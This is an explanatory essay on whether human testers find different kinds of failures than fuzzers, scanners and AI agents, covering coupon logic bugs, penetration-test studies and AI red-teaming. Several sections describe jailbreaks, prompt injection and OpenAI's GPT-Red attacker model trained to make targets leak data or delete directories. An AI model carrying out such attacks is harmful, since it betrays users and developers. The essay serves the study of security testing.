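# Do the Failures People Find Differ in Kind from Those Found by Automated Testing?

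## How failures are found and what a difference in kind would mean

Software and AI systems fail in ways their makers did not foresee, so organisations test them to find those failures before customers or attackers do. A failure is any behaviour that a system's makers or users would reject, whether or not anyone had written a rule against it. People do some of the testing by attacking systems under contract, reporting bugs for a reward, or trying to talk a language model into misbehaving. Automated tools also do some of it. They range from programs that feed random data into other programs to AI agents that read source code and plan an attack.

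People and automated tools both find a few failures quickly. Many other failures are rare or hard to reach, and people keep reporting some that automated tools had missed. The tools may not have run for long enough, or they may be unable to report such failures at all. The difference matters most when someone has to vouch for a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If its evidence comes mainly from automated tests that cannot report a certain class of failures, more testing of the same sort will not fill that gap in the argument.

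### The four steps of a search

Any search for failures, by a person or a program, has four steps: choosing where to look, producing an input, observing what the system does with it, and deciding whether that behaviour is a failure. Testing researchers call whatever makes this decision an oracle. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines a bug oracle as a program that determines whether an execution violates a specific security policy, but a person reading the screen can do the same job.

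An online shop might give each new customer a single-use discount code but, through an oversight, accept the same code repeatedly until the goods are free. Nothing crashes, every request is well formed, and every response is the normal confirmation page. But the shop has broken an invariant, a rule that a program is supposed to keep at all times and that often nobody has written down. A logic bug is a breach of an invariant that need not cause a crash or any other visible signal. Pellegrino and Balzarotti (2014) use the same case in *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications*. They point out that adding a product to the cart several times is a common feature, while adding a discount code several times is probably a flaw, and that a scanner without a proper model of the application can hardly distinguish the two.

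OSV's *CVE-2022-0689* (2022), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes this bug in microweber, a website builder, where customers could use a one-time coupon many times. GitLab's entry for the same bug, also titled *CVE-2022-0689* (2022), links to a report on a bug bounty site.

### Six searchers and one discount code

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other signals. An engineer takes the first step by picking a part of the program and writing a harness, which is code that passes the generated inputs to that part. The fuzzer then mutates a stock of sample inputs, keeps those that trigger new execution paths, and mutates them again, as *Orion* (2025) describes. It relies on crashes and sanitizers for the decision. Sanitizers are runtime checks that stop the program when it enters an invalid state, such as reading beyond the end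 of a block of memory. A fuzzer aimed at the shop might well send the same code twice and trigger the bug. But the shop would answer normally, so the fuzzer would miss the bug at the fourth step and go on to its next input without reporting anything.

A different oracle would change the outcome. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, mentions differential testing, in which the tool compares the behaviour of two programs that ought to agree. Manès and colleagues write that fuzz testing can check any security policy that is observable from an execution. Anthropic describes the related practice of property-based testing, in which a developer states an invariant and a framework generates valid inputs in search of a counterexample. If a developer writes "no code lowers a customer's bill more than once", the framework can search for violations, but a person has to think of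 the rule first.

A vulnerability scanner identifies the software on a machine, submits attack patterns, compares the responses with the signatures of known vulnerabilities and reports any matches, according to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency. Web scanners first crawl a site by following links and identifying forms, and *WebMaze* (2026) notes that they often struggle to reach states that are several steps deep. The discount page may require a login and a filled basket, so the scanner may never reach it. If it does, no signature matches, because the discount rule is specific to this shop.

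A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Testers usually run scanners, but they also read and think about the application. *Test Number of Times a Function Can Be Used Limits*, part of a guide from the web security non-profit OWASP, advises testers to review the project's documentation and explore the application for functions that should run only once, then devise ways to misuse them. It suggests applying a discount, returning to the discounts page and trying the same discount again. If the total falls a second time, the tester can recognise the failure by using ordinary knowledge of how shops make money as the oracle.

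A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of valid vulnerabilities. The hunter chooses where to look, and the organisation that pays decides whether the behaviour counts. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes for others, reported $89.1 million in payouts to researchers for the year to June 2026. One of its published cases is close to the discount example. According to Singh's *How a Business Logic Vulnerability Led to Unlimited Discount Redemption*, the payments company Stripe had offered a customer a discount that waived the fees on $20,000 of transactions. The customer accepted the offer 30 times and Stripe's system applied it every time, for a total of $600,000 in fee-free transactions. Stripe paid a bounty of $5,000.

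With AI systems the corresponding practice is red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave in order to learn how it fails. Two kinds of attack are especially common. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows the attacker instead of its user or developer. Neither produces anything like a crash. Harmful and helpful answers are both text, so a person or a program has to read them to tell them apart. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, red-teamers had to show that a language model significantly violated its model card, which outlines how the model should behave. Because a model's output varies from run to run, they also had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce the bad result. CSET (2024), a research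 centre at Georgetown University, reported that a team of judges worked through the weekend to evaluate each submission by hand.

A model-driven agent takes the same steps, but a language model directs them. In *RealVuln* (2026), a comparison of code scanners, the models could read files, search the code and run commands, forming hypotheses about how data moves through a program and refining them over several turns. On a live website, such an agent can log in and work through the pages behind the login, including the discount page. It may also recognise that a second discount is wrong, since a language model is trained on a lot of text about coupons. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues set six agents to find 132 real business-logic vulnerabilities, after removing names and other clues that could identify the applications. Even the best agent succeeded in only 23.11%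 of its attempts, each with a limit of 20 minutes and $5.

### Scripted and model-driven automation

Automated testing can be scripted or model-driven. Scripted testing follows fixed procedures and includes fuzzers, scanners and static analysers (programs that inspect code without running it). In model-driven testing, a language model chooses what to try and interprets the result. Anthropic illustrates the difference with its model Claude Opus 4.6, which looks at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody addressed, whereas a fuzzer feeds the code massive numbers of random inputs to see what breaks.

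Results for signature-matching tools do not carry over to agents. OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, an older page of guidance, states that a vulnerability scanner cannot detect business-logic flaws and that finding them depends on the tester's skill and creativity. This is true of tools that match signatures, but not of automation in general. Between them, the six agents that Yang and colleagues tested found 63 of the 132 business-logic bugs and missed the other 69.

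### Kind and degree

A difference in kind is a class of failures that a given method would never report, however long it ran. If the method could report them, but only rarely or with great effort, the difference is one of degree. Suppose trials are independent and each has a probability *p* of ending in a report of a particular failure. The chance of at least one report in *n* trials is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, a million trials give a 63% chance of a report and three million give 95%, so running more trials closes the gap. More trials don't help if *p* is zero, because the chance then stays at zero for every *n*.

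A tool that needs a million trials on average to find a failure has about a 37% chance of finding nothing in the first million, and its results would then look the same as those of a tool that could never find it. The two tools differ in mechanism. To report a failure, a tool must look in the right place, produce an input that triggers the failure, observe the effect and recognise it. If any of these steps is impossible, *p* is zero. The ordinary fuzzer in the shop cannot recognise the failure. CSET observes that frameworks for automated prompting handle only certain types of input, which rules out attacks that reach a model by another route. Pellegrino and Balzarotti built a tool with access to a shop's web pages but not its internal records, so it could not distinguish a misleading page from an order that the shop really had marked as paid.

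Whether a failure differs in kind depends on how the testing method is set up. Adding a rule about discount codes to a fuzzer makes it a different method, for which the bug differs only in degree. A claim that automation cannot find some class of failure is therefore incomplete unless it includes the tool and the oracle.

Studies that compare two methods often give their overlap, which is the share of all distinct failures that both methods reported. If people report 30 failures and a tool reports 40, with 10 in common, there are 60 distinct failures and the overlap is one in six. An overlap this low is weak evidence of a difference in kind, because two equally skilled people would also seldom find the same failures if there were many failures that were each unlikely to be found.

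### Type, severity and transfer

The failures people find can be compared with those found by automated testing in three ways, and a failure can stand out in one comparison but not in the others.

Type means the sort of failure. Software failures are usually classified by type using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The discount code fits MITRE's *CWE-837*, which covers products that should let someone perform an action only once but fail to enforce that limit. The microweber coupon bug, however, is labelled CWE-840, which MITRE's *Business Logic Errors* describes as an informal grouping that nobody should use to label actual vulnerabilities. Two bugs of the same type can therefore have different CWE numbers. The same page records a debate about whether business-logic flaws are a new concept or variations on well-known principles.

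CWE numbers also don't reflect how much an oracle has to know about the particular application, which is the property that matters most for automation. The 132 bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark span 36 CWE classes, although all of them break a rule specific to their application. Yang and colleagues' own scheme has three tiers. Low-level flaws break the rules of the language runtime, such as those for memory. Generic application flaws involve components that many programs share, such as databases and file systems. Business-logic flaws break one application's own policy about users, resources and workflows. This scheme suits the present question better because its tiers follow how much the oracle has to know.

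For AI systems, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) distinguishes an issue, such as hate speech, from an example of it and from the attack that elicits it. An ingenious attack may lead to an issue that everybody already knew about, which will be a new finding only if a study counts attacks rather than issues.

Severity is how much harm a failure can do. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10; in its current versions, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or above is critical. The microweber bug scored 5.3, and the Stripe report was also rated medium. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* cautions that CVSS does not measure risk. It also says that the database's staff assume the worst when a vendor withholds details, so a vulnerability with no published details scores 10. Scores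 also depend on the rater. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that in a set of 27 bugs found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, 14 had the wrong severity rating, and 13 of those ratings were too high. Tools that score each weakness separately can understate severity because, as NIST warns, several low-risk flaws may be dangerous in combination. If machines rate their own finds and people rate theirs, a comparison would mix differences in severity with differences between raters.

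Transfer means that an attack succeeds, or a bug pattern recurs, on a system other than the one where testers first found it. In conventional software, the exact input rarely transfers, because another shop has different pages and codes, but the pattern often does. For example, MITRE's examples of CWE-837 include a ticket-booking site that let a user lock a seat more than once and a library feature that let one person check out the same e-book repeatedly. With language models, the input itself may transfer. Participants in the 2023 red-teaming event at DEF CON looked for prompts that would draw unwanted responses from several models.

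Researchers usually express such results as an attack success rate, a term with two meanings. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines it as the share of probes that succeed. Others count the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and testers try every scenario ten times, the rate is 10% per attempt and about 65% per scenario.

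### Who found it?

The label "found by a person" is imprecise. HackerOne's account reasonably credits the Stripe customer, who noticed the opening and knew that the result was wrong, but an automated tool sent the 30 rapid requests in parallel. After Stripe's first repair, the discount could still be applied more than once when requests arrived almost together, which is hard to arrange by clicking.

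Language models have made such mixtures normal. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that, in the company's bounty programme for WordPress software, the share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by the following spring. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers use frontier models. It is unclear from either figure which of the four steps the AI performed. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, decided in May 2025 to require every reporter to state whether an AI had found the problem or written the report (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, the company's leaderboard now lists individual researchers and AI-powered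 collectives separately, but an individual who relies on AI throughout would presumably still be listed as an individual.

The category "found by a machine" is not clear-cut either, because people can guide the tool and judge its results. Pellegrino and Balzarotti's tool generated 3,145 test cases for seven shopping-cart programs and exposed ten previously unknown logic flaws, some of which let a customer shop for free. The researchers gave it recorded shopping sessions to learn from and wrote the rule it checked, roughly that a shop may confirm an order only if the customer has paid that shop the right price. After the tool flagged 909 violations, they checked the shops' records by hand and found that 60 of the test cases exposed real vulnerabilities. The rest were errors in what the shops displayed. The tool did the repetitive work of generating and running the tests, which people would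 have been unlikely to do by hand.

Judging bug reports is now partly automated. The software company Elastic built an AI system to sort incoming bug bounty reports, and on 764 reports with known outcomes it agreed with human security engineers 85% of the time. If a hunter finds a bug with a model's help, another model may therefore assess the report before any engineer sees it. The name on the report is weak evidence of whether a person or a model found the bug.

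## Three answers to the question

Bug bounty companies, AI developers and security researchers answer the question in three ways. Some think people find a different kind of failure from automated testing, because people know what a system is for. Others think people only find some failures sooner, and that automated testing will catch up as it gets more computation and better models. A third group thinks every method misses something, and that whether a person or a machine does the testing is not the important distinction. Most of those who give these answers sell, build or practise the kind of testing they defend.

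### People find another kind of failure

Kara Sprague is the chief executive of HackerOne, which sells access to human researchers and so has a commercial interest in their being hard to replace. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, July 2026), she conceded that AI has automated basic bug hunting. Once somebody finds one flaw, a model can search a whole codebase for similar ones in minutes, a job that used to take a researcher days. But she argues that models lack variety because their ideas follow their training data. A hundred runs produce "variations of one kind", whereas thousands of independent researchers bring starting points that no model shares. One result she lists is "the business logic flaw no scanner understands".

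Sprague gave examples that November, quoted by Zorz (2026) in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*: a refund process that someone can abuse, an approval that someone can bypass, and several harmless-looking behaviours that together let an attacker take over an account. She argues that a tester has to understand the intended process and imagine how an attacker might use it differently to recognise any of these.

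Sprague makes a stronger claim about scanners than about AI. She told Zorz that AI is "less reliable" on such flaws, which is a difference in degree, and she declined to say how long the human advantage will last. Researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's bounty platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier, and she argues that payouts would be falling if AI were displacing people. But better tools or more targets could raise payouts even if people had no special ability. She also told Zorz that 85% of respondents to HackerOne's 2026 research report were building their AI skills, and that the number of programmes that invite attacks on AI systems had doubled in two years.

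In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's AI red team (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start with the harm a product could do and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. The harm depends on what people use the product for. The same language model might help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and an invented detail that improves a story could injure a patient. A tester who sees only the model's output cannot tell whether such a detail is helpful or dangerous.

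They also think people are needed to define new harms. Safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, measure harms somebody has already described. When newer models seemed likely to be more persuasive, the team asked whether a criminal could use one to run scams, and built a working demonstration that talked to its victim by voice.

Recognising a failure may also take a person. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has turned to experts. In one operation, the testers played users in distress, and they are working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for which replies are risky. In another, they asked an image generator for people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying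 gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand. Someone had to think of counting to find the bias, because it shows only across the whole set and a single picture of a female secretary is not a failure.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that people are needed to judge everything that might happen between an AI system and its users. But they also rely heavily on PyRIT, their own software for generating attacks, running them and scoring the replies, and credit it with covering much more of the risk than manual work could. They argue that people are needed to choose where to look and decide what counts as a failure. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports a similar division in studies of red-teaming practice, with automation expanding coverage but lacking the contextual nuance and ethical reasoning needed to identify real-world harms.

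*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that the point about choosing where to look applies to every benchmark. A benchmark fixes a threat model, meaning the set of harms, types of attack and contexts it covers. An automated attacker may search that set better than any person, but "it has no way to notice that the set is missing entries". The paper compares this with the exclusion of women from clinical trials. Researchers could run such a trial flawlessly, and enrol ever more men, without learning how the drug affects women. Likewise, running more tests within a benchmark's set will not reveal a failure that lies outside it.

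The argument is sound for a tool with a fixed set of goals, but it does not establish that only a person can add goals or that people will notice the missing ones in time.

### The difference is one of degree

In *Finding Bugs*, a programmer who writes as matklad (2026) defends scripted tools on the ground that an engineer who learns of a missing rule can add it. matklad was responding to a complaint that a fuzzer had missed a tricky bug in a Rust library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The library returned the wrong match for one short pattern. Nothing crashed, and the fuzzer had no oracle, meaning a rule for telling a wrong match from a right one. matklad wrote a small fuzzer for the same library, and this fuzzer found a different bug and then the one in the complaint.

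The general advice is to compare a program's answers with known right ones, for instance from a slower and simpler version of the same algorithm. According to matklad, whoever designs a reliable system has a duty to give it an oracle, and should treat any bug the fuzzer misses as a bug in the fuzzer. The engineer should first change the fuzzer so that it can find this bug and related ones, and only then fix the program. The demonstration is weak evidence, as matklad admits, because its author knew which bug to look for. Somebody also has to report a missed bug before the engineer can improve the fuzzer, so people could go on finding bugs before the tools do indefinitely, even if the tools could later find every one of them.

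Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied attacks on language models on a practice platform run by their security company, Dreadnode, and found that automated attackers solved challenges more often than people did. They attribute this to systematic search, in which an automated attacker covers more of the possible attacks and persists where a person would give up.

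Mulla and colleagues also distinguish an attack's technique from how it is carried out. Even techniques that people usually associate with human creativity succeeded more often when automated. The researchers compare this to web security, where scanners took over much of the search for common flaws that testers had once looked for by hand, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. On this view, finding a failure may seem to require human insight today only because nobody has automated the search for it yet.

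Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that human intuition can reach a promising approach sooner, so they recommend that people pick the approach and machines work through the variations. But this advantage in speed is a difference in degree. The platform also gave both sides a goal for each challenge, such as extracting a secret string, and verified success automatically. *A Translational Note*, responding to this study among others, rightly objects that a contest in which the organisers supply the goal and the check for success can only compare how well people and machines produce inputs.

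OpenAI's researchers made a more ambitious case in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that they trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. They gave GPT-Red more computation for each attack, so that it could try a draft on the target, read the response and revise. They widened the range of situations it trained on by converting ordinary tasks, such as web browsing and coding, into settings where an attacker can alter part of what the target reads. They also increased its training to about the scale of some of OpenAI's largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

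GPT-Red, the attacker, trained together with its targets. It earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the target earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. As the targets improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Wallace and colleagues expect this to become a "flywheel", in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker.

Their account also includes a reply to Sprague's complaint about variety. When they trained the attacker against a single target, it often did settle on a narrow class of attacks. Adding many different targets encouraged it to look for the particular weaknesses of each. Some of the stronger and more complex classes of attack appeared only late in training, which suggests that the attacks a tool finds at one budget are a poor guide to those it would find at a larger one. Developers may therefore be able to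 get more variety with more training.

However, the variety was in the means of attack. The training environment set the goal, such as leaking private data or deleting a directory, and fixed which text or files the attacker could change. Wallace and colleagues concede in a footnote that their results do not make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, who may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack" that it had not explored. This is a large concession because Microsoft's team says that finding new scenarios is a large part of why people are needed.

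People also improve more slowly than models do. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If the same holds for people, human red-teamers may become ineffective against future models, and machines will account for a growing share of the failures that only one side can find. But the attackers in the experiment were models imitating human red-teamers, so the prediction about people is an extrapolation. The prediction also concerns skill at getting past a model's defences, which is of little use for noticing that a refund policy is open to abuse.

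### Every method has its own blind spots

In October 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, compared two automated tools' reports on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser (Groß, 2026, *Fuzzers vs. AI*). Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs around the clock. BigSleep is a model-driven system that reviews new code once a day and writes a test case for each bug it reports. Each tool reported many vulnerabilities that the other did not. Groß calls them "complementary approaches" and recommends that vendors use both. If a person had found one tool's share of these bugs, readers might have credited the difference to human insight.

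Fuzzers and language models search for bugs differently. A fuzzer can try an enormous number of inputs, but some bugs appear only when an input meets several exact conditions at once, and random changes seldom produce such an input. A language model can read the conditions in the code and write an input to fit them. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a system that combines language-model agents with a fuzzer for Java programs, and calls the two "Complementary, Not Interchangeable". As its title implies, adding computation helps little when the limitation is the search method.

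Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, included human testers in the comparison. Practitioners had asked them which techniques to use and whether automation alone would be enough. They applied four techniques to a large medical records system: penetration testing from a written plan, free exploration by human testers, scanners that attack the running application, and static analysers. Each technique found vulnerabilities that the other three missed, which was also the main finding of a study of smaller systems about ten years earlier. Elder and colleagues therefore advise any organisation that wants to find "all" its vulnerabilities to use as many techniques as its resources allow. Their advice gives human testing no special status and treats planned and exploratory testing as separate techniques, although people do both.

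Sprague's most general argument belongs with this view, although she uses it to defend human researchers. She writes that security depends on independence, so whoever checks a piece of work should not be whoever did it. If one model writes, reviews and approves the same code, the bugs it misses go undetected. This can also happen across an industry, because organisations that rely on the same few models inherit "the same blind spots at once", and capable attackers will look for them.

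Suppose ten reviewers check a piece of shared software, and each has a 50% chance of missing a certain bug. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same model, and that model either always catches the bug or always misses it, the chance stays at one in two because the other nine reviews add nothing to the first.

Sprague proposes "a different model, a different method or a different mind" as the remedy, and the first two need no extra person. To give people a special role, she must also show that people differ from one another more than models do. She made a cautious version of this claim to Zorz, saying that adding models does not necessarily bring the variety that adding people does, especially when the models have similar training data and examine the same targets. Fuzzilli and BigSleep do not settle whether she is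 right, because one of them is not a language model.

### What each answer predicts

The three answers imply different outcomes as automated search grows. If people find a different kind of failure, the number of failures that only people report should level off well above zero, and most of those remaining should depend on purpose or context. If the difference is one of degree, that number should keep falling. If each method misses different failures, the number will level off with any single tool, but adding a different tool will reduce it further without help from a person.

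To test this, researchers would have to vary the computing budget and the model separately. If the same model finds a failure after running for longer, the earlier difference was one of degree. If only a newer model finds it, the older model may have been unable to find it however long it ran. The difference would then have been one of kind for that tool, even though a better model removed it. "More computation and better models" therefore combines two claims, and only the one about computation is strictly about degree.

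Comparing tools with each other would help to separate the answers further. On the blind-spot view, two automated tools should differ from each other about as much as a tool and a person do. Sprague's argument implies that tools based on similar models will resemble each other more than they resemble people. If only the amount of search matters, any two searchers should overlap more the longer they both search. Elder and colleagues provide an early hint of blind spots, since their two static analysers had only ten of 823 vulnerabilities in common. Static analysers give the same results on every run, so stopping too early cannot explain the difference. It could explain a difference between fuzzers or agents, so researchers would need to run the same tool twice to see how much its own results vary.

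The answers also differ on what happens after developers fix the failures that machines find. For ordinary software, this question makes sense only if developers repair a whole class of bugs, because a patch may remove only one. Training a language model to resist one set of attacks, however, can change how it responds to others. If people and machines exploit the same weaknesses, training on machine-made attacks should also stop human ones, but if people find another kind of failure, their attacks should still succeed, particularly in scenarios that the training did not include. The blind-spot view predicts partial protection in both directions, so a model trained only on human attacks would remain vulnerable to some machine-made ones.

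Wallace and colleagues tried one version of this test. They trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, then replayed attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition. All of the replayed attacks failed. But the competitors had written them for other models and had no chance to adapt to the new one. New human attackers who could choose their own scenarios would be a harder test.

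## Manual penetration tests compared with automated tools

Several research groups have run human testers and automated tools on the same system, so that both had the same failures to find. Elder and colleagues made the fullest comparison with scripted tools, using four techniques to test OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system that clinics and medical researchers use around the world. The system has almost four million lines of code.

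### Four techniques on one medical records system

For planned testing, students and researchers wrote 131 test cases, mostly from an OWASP checklist of security requirements, and two people ran each case independently. For exploratory testing, 62 graduate students each spent three hours attacking the system without a script. Researchers also ran two scanners and two static analysers with their default rules.

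The researchers then removed false alarms and merged reports that a single fix would resolve. One scanner raised 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false, and the two scanners' 787 correct alerts came from only 23 vulnerabilities.

| Technique | Vulnerabilities | Rated "more severe" | Found by no other technique | Found per hour (student average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
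| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysers | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The four techniques found 1,033 distinct vulnerabilities. The scanners shared ten of their 23 with another technique. The static analysers shared only one of their 823, a server error page that revealed too much about the system, which all four techniques found. People therefore found 198 vulnerabilities and the tools found 845, but both found only ten of the same ones, an overlap of about 1%.

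The small overlap between people and tools may not mean that they find different kinds of failure, because the two sorts of tool overlapped even less. Human testers found ten of the scanners' 23 vulnerabilities, and the static analysers found one. Whether a technique attacked the running application or read its source code seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a tool used it. The human testers, like the scanners, worked on the running application. Nobody read the code by hand, so we cannot tell from the study whether a person would have found what the static analysers found.

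### Types of weakness

Some types of weakness were found almost entirely by people. The testers found 12 failures of security logging and monitoring, such as an application not recording an event it should, and the tools found none. Another 17 failures involved identification and authentication, which concern how a system checks who its users are. Planned testing found 13 of these and exploratory testing found 10, while the static analysers found two and the scanners one.

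However, most of what the exploratory testers found was more ordinary. Of their 185 vulnerabilities, 100 were cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in another user's browser. Scanners have rules for detecting this, and the ones in the study reported a few cases, but they had probably not reached most of the pages where it occurred. Elder and colleagues had started them from only six of the 131 test cases, because one scanner ran out of memory and crashed when a recording contained more than about six web requests. More starting points and more memory might have closed much of this gap, which makes it a difference in degree.

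The planned tests found at least one vulnerability in each of the nine OWASP Top Ten categories that the study could test, more than any other technique. Exploratory testing, the scanners and the static analysers each covered seven. The wider coverage is probably due more to the checklist than to the people using it, since people also did the exploratory testing.

### Severity and speed

Elder and colleagues conclude that exploratory testing found more of the severe vulnerabilities than static analysis did, by 165 to 142. This result depends heavily on how they assigned severity. They counted a vulnerability as less severe if any tool had labelled it low. A vulnerability that only people had found had no such label, so it counted as more severe unless the researchers downgraded it. They downgraded some after talking to the OpenMRS developers, who were not worried about error messages that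 exposed parts of the source code, because that code is public.

The researchers also downgraded 233 of the static analysers' findings, all involving requests that the application did not restrict tightly enough. The analysers had rated these high or above, but a scanner had rated a similar flaw low. Without that decision, the static analysers would have had 375 vulnerabilities in the more severe group, over twice as many as the exploratory testers. The researchers kept the 100 cross-site scripting flaws in that group, reasoning that flaws students found so quickly would be easy to exploit. Both decisions are defensible, but together they determine which technique has the most vulnerabilities in the more severe group.

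The order of the OWASP Top Ten, a second measure of severity, gives a different result. The list puts broken access control first, and the static analysers found 261 of the 292 vulnerabilities in that category. But 233 of those are the ones the researchers had moved down. The list also ranks whole categories, so it is a poor guide to how much harm a particular flaw could do.

The hourly rates come from 12 student teams, who timed themselves. Exploratory testing found vulnerabilities faster than the other three techniques, by a statistically significant margin. But researchers who used the static analysers found 18 to 32 vulnerabilities an hour, at least 15 times the students' rate. Practice with a tool may therefore matter more than the choice between automated and manual testing.

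The techniques also took unequal amounts of time, so the totals in the table do not show which would find the most vulnerabilities for the same effort. The exploratory testers spent 186 hours and found 185 distinct vulnerabilities, or about one an hour. Different students often reported the same flaw, which lowered that rate. Each static analyser took the researchers more than 20 hours.

The students had a median of one year's experience in industry, and most had done little security work before the course, so professionals might have found subtler flaws. But few organisations can have 62 people explore one application, and a group that size will try more things than an ordinary test team. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

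### What held up from earlier studies

Elder and colleagues set out to repeat earlier work from their own university, North Carolina State. In *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, Austin and colleagues (2013) had used the same four techniques on three smaller medical records systems: OpenEMR, Tolven eCHR and PatientOS. (Their scanner worked only on web applications, so they did not use it on PatientOS.) They found that the techniques' results overlapped little. Austin's 2011 thesis on the first two systems, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, reported that almost no individual vulnerability was found by more than one technique. This result held up when Elder and colleagues repeated the work on OpenMRS.

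The earlier work's ranking of techniques by speed did not recur on OpenMRS. In OpenEMR, the scanner had found 71 vulnerabilities an hour and exploratory testing had found 0.4. One person had explored Tolven for 15 hours without finding any. On OpenMRS, exploratory testing was the fastest technique and scanning was the slowest.

Part of the reversal may come from counting. The earlier study credited the scanner with 710 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR and seems to have counted each correct alert as a separate vulnerability. On OpenMRS there were about 34 correct alerts per vulnerability, a ratio that would reduce the 710 to about 21. Elder and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference but could not confirm it, because the earlier papers do not give their counting rules. Metro's thesis from the same university, *An Empirical Case Study to Compare the Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2020),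 again found automated penetration testing the fastest. Claims that people or tools are more efficient should be treated with caution, because results have varied this much even within one research group.

Austin and colleagues also divided vulnerabilities into design flaws (problems with a system's architecture) and implementation bugs (mistakes in the code). Planned manual testing found the most design flaws, and static analysis found the most implementation bugs. This result comes closer to showing a difference in kind than the overlap figures do.

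Kupsch and Miller, in *Manual vs. Automated Vulnerability Assessment*, found a similar division in Condor, a system that schedules computing jobs across many machines. Unlike the testers on OpenMRS, their analysts read the source code. They started from the system's most valuable resources, such as files that control what runs with full privileges, and worked outwards to see how an attacker might reach them. They found most of the study's 15 serious vulnerabilities this way.

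Two commercial static analysers then examined the same version of Condor. Fortify found six of the 15, and Coverity found one of those six. The tools also reported more than 18,000 other possible defects or repeats. Of the nine vulnerabilities that both tools missed, eight were design flaws. The ninth was in code that the tools skipped because it did not compile on the test machine. One of the design flaws let users tamper with other people's saved work because the system never checked who they were. Kupsch and Miller thought this flaw would be hard for a tool to find because the tool would have to infer that a check should be there.

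Not every design flaw on their list takes that sort of understanding to find. One was an outdated encryption library, which existing tools can detect by checking it against a list of vulnerable versions. The comparison also favours people, because the tools were measured against a list that came mostly from a manual assessment. The researchers checked a sample of the tools' other reports for serious vulnerabilities that the analysts had missed and found none, but there were too many reports to check them all.

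Studies without human testers can suggest gaps in automated tools but cannot confirm them. In *Comparative evaluation of approaches & tools for effective security testing*, Qadir and colleagues (2025) ran nine free scanners and static analysers on 75 web applications. The tools found nothing in one of the OWASP Top Ten categories and in eight of the 25 categories on MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses. The tools may be unable to find these weaknesses, or the applications may not have had them.

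### From scripted tools to AI agents

Missing permission checks are a good test of whether the old division still holds, because Kupsch and Miller had rated them difficult for tools to find. OpenEMR, one of the systems in the 2013 study, offers some evidence. In 2018 a team found 22 vulnerabilities by reading its source code without automated testing tools, according to SC Magazine. One let an attacker bypass the patient portal's login and view other people's records.

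In April 2026 the security company AISLE (2026) announced that its AI analyser had found 38 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR. The largest group in AISLE's list of advisories is missing or incorrect authorisation, where the software does not properly check whether a user may see or change something. SecurityWeek reports that this group made up the majority. A model-driven tool can therefore report many failures of a type that once seemed to need a person to find. AISLE sells the analyser, and it called all 38 vulnerabilities critical in its headline although only two had that official rating. No one tested the same version by hand, so it is unclear what else a person would have found.

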